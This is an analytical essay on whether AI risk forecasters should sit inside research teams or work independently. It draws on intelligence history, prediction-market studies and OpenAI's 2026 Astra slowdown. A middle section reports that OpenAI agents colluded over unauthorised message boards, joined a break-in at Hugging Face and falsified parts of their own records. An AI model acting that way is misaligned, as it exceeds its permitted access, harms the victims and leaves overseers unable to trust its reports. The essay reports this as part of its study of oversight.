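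| Second patron | Officers on loan to the National Intelligence Council | Many could return to their home agencies |

Protections existed in name only when the people receiving the bad news could change them. This is a serious problem at OpenAI, where the chief executive controls both the membership of the Safety Advisory Group and the resources for safety work. A five-year term for the head of forecasting would provide little protection if the chief executive could shorten it. Letting only the board end the term early would strengthen it, though OpenAI's board can lose a fight with the chief executive, as it did in November 2023.

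Having a second patron did the most to protect individuals. Officers on loan to the council had careers elsewhere, as METR's staff do. But this doesn't protect the work. The council lost its expertise when the officers went home, and METR still needs OpenAI's permission to see the company's models. A patron who can demand that the work continue is more valuable. Congress did this for the Pentagon's testing office, but it required only that the office exist. Requiring minimum staffing or a published report might have preserved more of it.

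Making forecasters too hard to remove could also protect a unit that wastes money, as Grassley thought the Office of Net Assessment did. With only a few major models to forecast each year, neither the unit nor its critics could easily prove who was right. A company could let managers dismiss forecasters for poor work but require a written reason to the board, with the disputed forecasts attached. Gabbard's office gave two different reasons for removing the council's leaders, and a requirement like this would have forced it to choose one and support it.

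Looking only at units that have survived may also make independence seem safer than it is. Suppose each unwelcome forecast carries a 10% chance that leaders will close the unit. A candid unit that issues four such forecasts a year has a 43% chance of lasting two years, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. A timid unit that issues one a year has an 81% chance. If there were equal numbers of each at the start, only about 35% of the units left after two years would be candid. An observer who asked the surviving units about reprisals would therefore hear mostly from staff who had issued few unwelcome forecasts.

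## What distance costs in information, and whether that information improves forecasts

Supporters of embedding think that forecasters who work at a distance from research leaders lose more in information than they gain in protection from pressure. This is true only if outsiders miss things that matter and seeing those things improves forecasts. There is good evidence that outsiders miss a great deal. There is much less evidence that knowing more makes forecasts more accurate, and people who know a project well are often badly wrong about it.

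### What outsiders can't see

Someone forecasting whether the next model will cross the cyber threshold within 90 days would want several kinds of information that companies normally keep private.

| Information | Why it matters to the forecast | What an outsider can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased results | They show how fast hacking scores are rising during training | Scores of models already on sale |
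| Training plans | They show how much hacking practice the model will get | Executives' public remarks and job advertisements |
| Compute schedules | They show how large the run is and when it should finish | Estimates from chip purchases and data centres |
| Incident records | They show what models have already done without permission | Incidents the company chooses to disclose |
| Informal talk | It carries hunches and worries that nobody writes down | Press reports and former employees |

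Even outsiders a company invites to test a model may see little of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that many testers get only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not examine its inner workings. Testers often have only days for work that takes weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

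Deeper access could improve forecasts as well as tests. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and Charnock and colleagues say that testers who can see those probabilities get less noisy results. A forecaster might also notice that a model which still fails a hacking exercise gives the right answer a higher probability each week. But Charnock and colleagues argue from how the methods work, and do not measure how much accuracy improves with deeper access.

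### How much a training plan is worth

The earlier hypothetical about three training plans gives a rough idea of what one piece of information can be worth. Research leaders had a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of choosing plans with risks of 70%, 35% and 10% respectively. A forecaster who gives the correct probability, p, can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p). An outsider who knows the odds but not the leaders' choice should forecast 47.5%, and can expect a score of about 0.249. An insider who knows the choice can expect:

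0.5 × (0.7 × 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.35 × 0.65) + 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.191

Knowing the plan therefore improves the expected score by almost a quarter. The insider would lose that advantage only if every forecast were too high or too low by about 25 percentage points. In the earlier comparison of embedded and independent teams, a bias of about 11 points was enough to erase the embedded team's advantage, because its information gave it a smaller lead.

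The value of access depends on what an outsider could have guessed without it. If everyone expected the leaders to choose the first plan, a copy of the plan would tell a forecaster very little. If the leaders kept changing their minds, the forecaster would need to hear about each change, and a month-old copy might be misleading.

### Curveball

The source known as Curveball shows what can happen when forecasters receive information without its history. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, he told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports to American analysts. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

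According to the Robb-Silberman commission, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. An American doctor who met him in 2000 suspected he had a drinking problem. In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA operations officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. The analysts who relied on him in that October's National Intelligence Estimate did not hear these doubts. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied.

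An AI forecaster who sees only summaries could make a similar mistake. A summary might state that a model failed 40 hacking exercises but leave out that the testing software kept crashing. A researcher who was present for the tests would know to ignore the result.

But a forecaster who hears about the problem may still not take it seriously. By December 2002, CIA operations officers were arguing with the agency's own weapons analysts about Curveball. The analysts now had the warning they had lacked in October, but they found his technical detail convincing and continued to trust him.

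### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders tried to learn what a company already knew, and their attempt is unusually well documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They tried to find out why AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another and joined in the attack. Their main evidence was transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

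OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators ended up making three, because the evidence arrived in stages.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of activity, though most of the relevant activity was still missing |
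| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete sequence of events |

Between the last two visits, OpenAI checked the investigators' work and found that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The larger set showed, among other things, that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this. OpenAI doesn't seem to have delayed out of reluctance, since it was still investigating the attack and invited the investigators back twice.

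The agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The omitted questions matter most for forecasting the next model. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too.

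Some of the best leads for a forecaster came from the investigators' conversations with OpenAI researchers. Several researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not look into that training because it was out of scope. The report doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff noticed the message boards, but if they noticed in May, an embedded forecaster could have heard about them weeks before the attack in July.

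The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation would require outsiders to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff, and that this could take weeks or months. That is too slow for many 90-day forecasts unless the outsiders are already in place when the question arises.

The additional data was also hard to review. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR thinks others probably remain. OpenAI's own staff would have had the same amount of text to read. Access to a company's records is of limited use to forecasters who can't read them all, though someone who has worked on the project will have a better idea of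 where to look.

### Who sits near whom at Google

Informal information may not travel far, even within a company. In 2005 Google began running internal prediction markets, in which employees used play money to buy shares that paid out if a particular event happened. If a share that pays 1 costs 0.30, the traders collectively think the event has about a 30% chance. Questions included how many people would use Gmail and whether Google would open an office in Russia.

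In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) compared employees' trades with the locations of their desks. People who shared an office traded most alike, and the similarity declined with distance across a floor. People on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

Google's American employees moved offices about once every 90 days, and the researchers used these moves to show that managers seating like-minded people together couldn't fully explain why people who sat close together traded alike. Professional friendships, shared email lists and working in the same part of the company also made trades more alike, but sitting close together mattered most.

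This is an argument for seating a forecasting team among the researchers. A team two floors away could receive every document it asks for and still miss what researchers say to each other at their desks. But the trades date from 2005 to 2007, and staff at an AI company may now hear as much through internal messages as from the person beside them. If so, access to the company's Slack channels could matter more than where the team sits.

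The study also can't show whether neighbours shared facts or mistakes. This matters because combining forecasts works best when their errors are unrelated. If ten forecasters each have errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of about 5 points when their errors are unrelated, but about 11 points when the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5. An embedded forecaster who absorbs the researchers' opinions along with their news may add little to what the researchers already think.

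### How well analysts with secrets forecast

Intelligence agencies can provide many more scored forecasts than AI companies. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each one a numerical probability, and subject experts later judged whether the event had happened.

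The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), whereas always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula that made every forecast more extreme would have reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They tuned the formula on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

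In *Judging political judgment* (2014), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, doubted that the score proved as much as it seemed to. They pointed out that 96% of the forecasts were for events less than a year away. Over half were nearly certain and correct, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts had rated the questions' difficulty only after learning the answers, when a surprising event can look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also reported that the best teams in their own forecasting tournament had achieved similar scores over similar periods using public information.

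*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 national security officials and found them significantly more overconfident than participants in Tetlock and Mellers's project. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who answered the same questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Working with secret information evidently doesn't prevent overconfidence by itself. This result and the Canadian one can both be right, because the Canadian analysts wrote formal assessments that colleagues and managers would read, whereas the officials answered a survey.

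### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The project's volunteers forecast world events, and it called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". People often cite its win as proof that amateurs with internet access beat analysts with classified information by 30%. If that were true, it would seriously weaken the argument that AI forecasters need inside access.

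The figure usually refers to a comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market on a classified network that only government analysts could use. On the same questions, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies of this kind, calls the popular version of the claim a misconception. The project's best method was an algorithm that combined people's forecasts, giving some more weight than others, while the analysts' forecast was the price in their prediction market. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the difference could come from how the forecasts were combined.

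*Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* defends the result, partly because the project also beat four other research teams by 35% to 72%. But it concedes that a strict like-for-like comparison was impossible because there was no superforecaster market that year. Goldstein's comparison also used the project's survey forecasters in general, not superforecasters alone. Oliver, a commenter on the review, lists two other explanations that Goldstein and his colleagues considered. The project paid its forecasters, and analysts may have trusted information too much because it was secret. Oliver asked whether anyone had separated these effects from the algorithm's effect.

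The classified market did not beat the public one, as it should have if secret information helped greatly on these questions. This is still evidence against the view that access is decisive, though low trading on the classified market may have hidden some of the advantage. The questions also concerned elections, wars and treaties, which newspapers cover closely. People outside an AI company can't follow a training run in the newspaper, so access should help more in AI forecasting.

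### Traders, reports and readers

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the same classified market to study people who all had access to secrets. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by leading intelligence analysts and posted them there as questions. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities.

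On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average, and the reports' were off by 0.416. Traders' access to later news didn't seem to explain the gap, because the market's lead was greatest on questions posted soon after a report came out and smallest on those posted after more than 50 days. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market probably did better because of how it combined opinions.

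Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell* and found that the five readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports were less accurate, at 0.252, and strongly correlated with their own opinions. The study may therefore have measured how hard it is to turn someone else's prose into a number. Mandel concluded that it couldn't settle whether the reports were better than the market.

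The change in the readers' own forecasts is more relevant to the question of access. After reading the reports and taking account of recent events, the readers improved their average Brier score from 0.194 to 0.150. If the reports caused all of that gain, expert information would have helped substantially. However, there were only five readers, and some of the gain probably came from the news. The improvement also looks weaker when counted by forecast, since 113 became more accurate and 91 less accurate.

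In 37 cases, the readers changed their forecasts in the opposite direction from the one a report implied, and in 32 of those the change made them more accurate. They apparently learned from the report's explanation while rejecting its conclusion. A forecaster at an AI company might likewise gain more from seeing the researchers' evidence than from hearing their interpretation of it.

### People who forecast their own projects

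Unlike most intelligence analysts, insiders at an AI company are also forecasting the results of their own work. Google's prediction markets suggest that this makes people too hopeful. Cowgill and colleagues found that traders overpriced outcomes good for Google by about 10 percentage points. When a question had two possible answers, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened about 20% of the time. The bias was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's shares rose.

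All of this optimism came from the types of questions whose outcomes Google's employees could most directly control, so the employees were least reliable on the subjects where they had the greatest advantage over outsiders.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had as much as 25% less mean squared error than those of the companies' experts. The most notable bias at Google was optimism, but it shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. A forecasting team that answers many questions and sees the results might improve in the same way, but a team that only forecasts the risks of three large models a year would have little chance to learn.

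Doctors who lead clinical trials show a stronger version of the same problem. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared these doctors' forecasts for their own trials with the results.

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The trial achieved its main scientific goal | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| It recruited enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
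| It closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The doctors had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. In pairs of trials where one achieved its main goal and the other did not, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 77% of the time. But optimism made their forecasts inaccurate. Their average Brier score for the main goal was 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. For closing on time it was 0.52, worse than the 0.14 they would have scored by always forecasting the usual rate.

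The direction in which this kind of optimism would bias risk forecasts is less clear. A researcher who is too hopeful about a model's abilities will overstate the chance that it crosses the cyber threshold, while one who is too hopeful about the safeguards will understate the chance that it does any damage. An embedded team could make both errors at once. It might also expect training to finish sooner than it will, and so predict the danger for one 90-day window when it belongs in the next.

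### Experts and superforecasters on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included shorter-term questions so that it could compare the two groups' accuracy. By 2025 several of the AI questions had resolved, and both groups had badly underestimated progress.

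| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

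The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped the experts. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions, which also covered other subjects.

Four related questions are not much evidence. AI improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that alone could explain every row of the table. Someone who was always enthusiastic about AI would have done well on all four questions without any special knowledge. The tournament also compared people by expertise rather than by access to inside information. An AI professor may know a great deal about how models learn without knowing what OpenAI will train next month.

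Still, the results are evidence against relying on superforecasters alone, without people who know the technology. Good general forecasters rely on how often similar things have happened before, which can fail when a field is changing quickly. Trusting the usual rate would have improved clinical trial leaders' forecasts, but people forecasting AI in 2022 would have been more accurate if they had expected a break with the past.

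### What people inside the companies expect

Staff at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both groups answered in August and had similar views about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how quickly it would improve.

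Inside knowledge is one possible reason for the high expectations of Anthropic's staff, who can use models before release and see how much of the company's research is already done by AI. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees would profit if they turned out to be right. The survey can't separate these explanations. In the tournament, the group with the higher forecasts was closer to the truth, which is a reason not to dismiss the staff as biased just because their expectations are high.

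People with full access to the same company can also describe its progress differently. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

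The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. These statements can both be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI could do a large share of that work and progress would only keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu might also have been thinking of newer results than those in the October account.

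The difference matters a lot to a forecaster because a faster pace could bring a dangerous ability forward by months. Someone with the index and its underlying records could investigate which description fits better, while an outsider has to choose between two public statements. But both statements came from the company itself, so even people who have the data can evidently interpret them in more than one way.

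### Whether the companies keep score

The simplest test of whether access improves AI forecasts would be to compare insiders' past forecasts with what happened, but no frontier developer appears to publish a scored record of those forecasts.

AI companies are not the only organisations that don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe that most intelligence organisations don't either, and so don't know what biases their analysts have. The Canadian unit was an exception because its analysts expressed their forecasts as numbers. Even so, about 20% of those numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, often because nobody had defined the event precisely enough. An AI company that used a term like "significant cyber ability" in its forecasts would have the same problem.

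Almost twenty years ago, Google let outside economists use its internal prediction markets to measure employees' optimism about Gmail and other products. It has not published scores from any similar markets it may have run on when its models will become dangerous.

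## How decision-makers use forecasts, and whom they believe

An accurate and honest forecast can change nothing, because the people who receive it usually already have their own view. Stephen Marrin, an intelligence scholar, has studied how far analysts should be from decision-makers and why strategic analysis seldom affects American foreign policy. His work helps assess whether research leaders at an AI company would listen more to forecasters who worked alongside them.

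### Leaders who have already formed a view

In 2007 Marrin asked whether analysts should work closely with decision-makers or keep their distance. *Producer-client paradigms for defense intelligence* (Pothoven, Rietjens and de Werd, 2022) quotes his later summary of the usual answer, which he calls the proximity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the closer analysts are to decision-makers, the more influential but less accurate their analysis becomes.

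If the hypothesis is right, a company might do better with the less accurate team. Suppose an independent unit warns about 80% of dangerous models and leaders act on 40% of its warnings. The company then takes precautions with 32% of dangerous models. If an embedded team warns about only 60% of them but leaders act on 70% of its warnings, the company takes precautions with 42%.

Working closely with decision-makers may not help analysts much if Marrin is right about why strategic analysis has limited influence. He argues that policymakers assess a situation themselves while deciding what to do, so analysts repeat a step that the policymakers have already taken. The analysts' assessment is redundant if it agrees with the policymakers' own, and policymakers prefer their own if the two differ.

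Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who directed the US Navy's war planning before Pearl Harbor, was an extreme case. He had no experience of intelligence analysis but thought his own officers had better strategic judgement than the Navy's intelligence staff. He began sending out his own estimates without consulting them. Pothoven and colleagues cite a historian's view that this was a major cause of the failure to anticipate Japan's attack.

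Senior people can have better reasons than Turner's for trusting themselves. An article in War on the Rocks points out that policymakers often rose because of good judgement and know their foreign counterparts personally, while the analysis they receive is typically anonymous and written by junior staff who aren't responsible for acting on it. A research leader who has trained several generations of models may likewise see little reason to defer to a forecaster who has never trained one.

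Some policymakers ignore analysis because it doesn't help with what they are trying to do. *Policymakers Perspective on Intel*, a CIA article, describes a 1987 class in which Ambassador Robert Blackwill told intelligence managers that he had never read the CIA's analytic papers when he was a policy official. He called the papers "nonadhesive" because the analysts did not know what he was trying to accomplish. They also did not know that he was in effect the Secretary of State on certain European issues.

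Blackwill's complaint is a good argument for closeness. If a mid-level researcher will decide next week how much hacking practice goes into a training run, a forecast addressed to the chief executive may reach the wrong person. An embedded team is more likely to know who is deciding and when. Another CIA article, *Synthesizing with Clients*, adds that only analysts seem to have feared that closeness would taint analysis. But policymakers might not notice if analysts were telling them what they wanted to hear, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that closeness is safe.

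### The State Department's pessimists on Vietnam

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had close access to its readers in the 1960s and was often right about Vietnam, yet it did little to change the war. Thomas Hughes, who directed the bureau from 1963 to 1969, describes its reporting as "tenaciously pessimistic" in *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*. The bureau doubted that South Vietnam's governments could last, thought the American military was undercounting the enemy, and expected North Vietnam to keep fighting despite heavy bombing. In April 1965, three months before President Johnson decided to send many more troops, it argued that American troops would not stabilize the South and would eventually provoke hostility to the United States.

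The bureau had opportunities to make its case. Its director briefed the department's top officials the morning after a memorandum reached their desks, and its analysts were available for follow-up meetings. The memoranda were signed and circulated widely within the government. No more than a dozen professionals worked on Vietnam, so readers could easily find out who was responsible for a judgement.

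Hughes commissioned a review of this work in 1968. Time magazine reported in 1971 that the bureau had been right in almost every case, but that is probably too generous. Former members of the bureau wrote the review, and Prados notes in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* that part of it treated as real a North Vietnamese attack in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964 that never happened. The bureau also warned that China might intervene if American attacks on the North went too far. China never sent combat troops as it had in Korea, but we can't tell whether the warning was right, because the United States never invaded the North.

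Hughes thinks the bureau had freedom but little influence partly because it was small enough for civilian supporters of the war to tolerate and for military leaders to ignore. But in October 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended reprimanding, if not firing, the bureau's leaders for disputing military statistics.

Many of the people the bureau needed to persuade already had doubts. Hughes lists senior officials who supported the war in public but opposed it in private, often in confidential memos to the president. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wrote in his memoir that Johnson told him he secretly agreed with the pessimists but could not withdraw "without being torn apart by the Kennedys". The memoir appeared decades later, so the wording may not be exact. If the account is broadly right, a better forecast would not have changed Johnson's decision,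 because he feared the political consequences of withdrawing.

A research leader might believe a 70% forecast and still go ahead with the run, because postponing it would let a competitor release first. Forecasters can't fix that by improving their methods or by moving into or out of the research team.

The bureau had more influence under Roger Hilsman, Hughes's predecessor, who knew President Kennedy's circle and answered Kennedy's questions directly. Prados recounts that Kennedy sent Hilsman to South Vietnam in January 1962. Hilsman adopted a British adviser's ideas for resettling and controlling the rural population, and Kennedy asked him to write a paper on how to carry them out. Hilsman had become an advocate of a policy whose results his own analysts would have to judge. In the spring of 1963, as he was moving to a policy job, an interagency estimate on Vietnam came out less pessimistic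 than the bureau's analysts were. Hughes attributes the difference partly to Hilsman's move and partly to the CIA director's insistence on consulting policymakers. This episode fits the proximity hypothesis much better than the bureau's record under Hughes does.

### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021, the United States and Britain warned allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they later published some of the intelligence. Britain sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons in January 2022. French and German officials knew that Russian troops were gathering but doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave overland.

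Allies doubted American and British accounts of Putin's intentions partly because both governments had used a false estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 to argue for war. Allies could check reports of troop movements against satellite photographs, but they had to take claims about his intentions more on trust.

After the invasion, Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had doubted that Russia would invade, he said, because it thought conquering Ukraine would take too heavy a toll on Russia. The French were right about the toll but wrong to think it would deter Putin. American officials overestimated the Russian army and feared that Kyiv could fall within days.

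Public alarm was hurting Ukraine's economy, which gave its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a different reason to play down the warnings. A forecast is harder to accept when acknowledging it publicly does damage. Executives who have just sold shares to the public may also find it hard to accept a forecast that their next model will be dangerous.

A simple calculation shows how much a forecaster's reputation can matter. Suppose a research leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is dangerous, and believes that the forecasting team warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When the team issues a warning, the leader should raise the estimate to:

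(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If past false alarms have convinced the leader that the team issues warnings on half of all safe models, the same warning raises the leader's estimate to only 31%. The leader's initial estimate matters just as much. A leader who fully trusts the team but starts at 2% should move to about 16% after the warning, which may not be enough to stop a training run.

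An embedded team can use months of conversations to shift that starting point. A separate unit may find it easier to keep the trust of the board, which has reason to wonder whether an embedded team's reassurance comes from the research leaders. The public has even more reason to believe outsiders such as METR. The best arrangement for making a forecast credible therefore depends on who has to believe it. Even close allies can read the same evidence differently, as the French and Americans did.

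### What readers think a "serious possibility" means

Decision-makers can also believe a forecast but misunderstand it. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate said that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later recalled that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

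Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. If the directors of an AI company read that its next model had a "serious possibility" of crossing the cyber threshold, one could take this to mean a 20% chance and another an 80% chance, and neither would know that they disagreed.

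Later experiments found similar confusion among other readers. David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines phrases such as "very likely" as numerical ranges. Many readers chose figures closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found in 1990 that people tend to prefer giving forecasts in words but receiving them as numbers, so forecasters who are free to choose the format will probably use words.

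Expressing uncertainty in numbers also seems to affect decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical scenarios that described uncertainty in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to the common worry that numbers make uncertain judgements look too solid. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. Choices about hypothetical raids are also easier than deciding to delay a real product, so the experiments are only modest evidence that numerical forecasts would make AI executives more careful.

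### A prediction market that few people used

American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020 that collected roughly 190,000 numerical forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market.

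They interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong and sorted the answers into five explanations.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees whose answers fitted it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of career incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
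| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of methods that people could not follow | 8% |

Nobody had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the prediction market from IARPA, which had helped create it, but then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency shouldn't run a finished system, and the funding ran out in 2020. Some analysts also had reasons to avoid the market, which gave junior and senior analysts' views the same standing and could leave a record of who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed that its users were "bored" colleagues without a real job.

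Policymakers often did not see how to use the numbers. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market did not collect systematically. Forecasters at an AI company could avoid the second problem by writing a page of explanation for each number.

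Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter could have changed the outcome. If a senior official had regularly asked for the market's forecast, analysts would have had a reason to supply it. Samotin and colleagues also asked whether agencies should require analysts to cite such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent said yes, though some of the others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

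These interviews indicate what officials believed, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers found interviewees mainly through their own contacts. They inferred the explanations from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects last, and counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three authors thought it fitted. Officials may also have had better reasons to be indifferent than the study suggests, since Mandel disputes the evidence that the market was more accurate than ordinary reports.

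The market had secret information and many forecasters, and no research leader or policymaker controlled its prices. It still had little influence because hardly anyone in authority asked for its forecasts. An AI company could have the same problem with either an embedded team or a separate unit. If the chief executive asks for the 90-day estimate at every meeting about a large training run, research leaders will learn to read it beforehand. That habit could end under the next chief executive unless the company makes asking for the estimate a formal step.

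### From test results to a slowdown at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best public example of an AI risk finding that led quickly to action. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI's posts describe most of the events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
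|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI afterwards paused certain frontier training for two weeks |
| Early August | Several days of tests showed large gains in Astra's coding and hacking ability, and experts gave their own assessments |
| 6–7 August | OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out Critical ability, and announced this along with a pause in Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
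| 18 August | Many Astra workloads were still paused, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release |

The Astra finding did not cause all of this. In September, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and the pause may well have begun before the finding. In August, the company had given both the finding and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

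The measures that applied only to Astra are easier to attribute to the finding. OpenAI paused some Astra work on 7 August and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. For other advanced models, it required such monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. The Astra measures followed from the finding within about a day, which is fast for a decision that delayed the company's own research.

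OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The announcement says only that the evidence "led us to conclude" that Critical ability was possible. None of the posts confirms that the finding went through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, as it normally would. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the finding with reporters on 18 August, but that doesn't establish whether he made the decision, supported it or only explained it.

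### What Astra says about the July merger

The finding came weeks after OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive, and about a week after it reportedly disbanded Preparedness. The new structure evidently did not stop staff from delivering news that was expensive to act on, or leaders from acting on it, which counts against the strongest fears about the merger.

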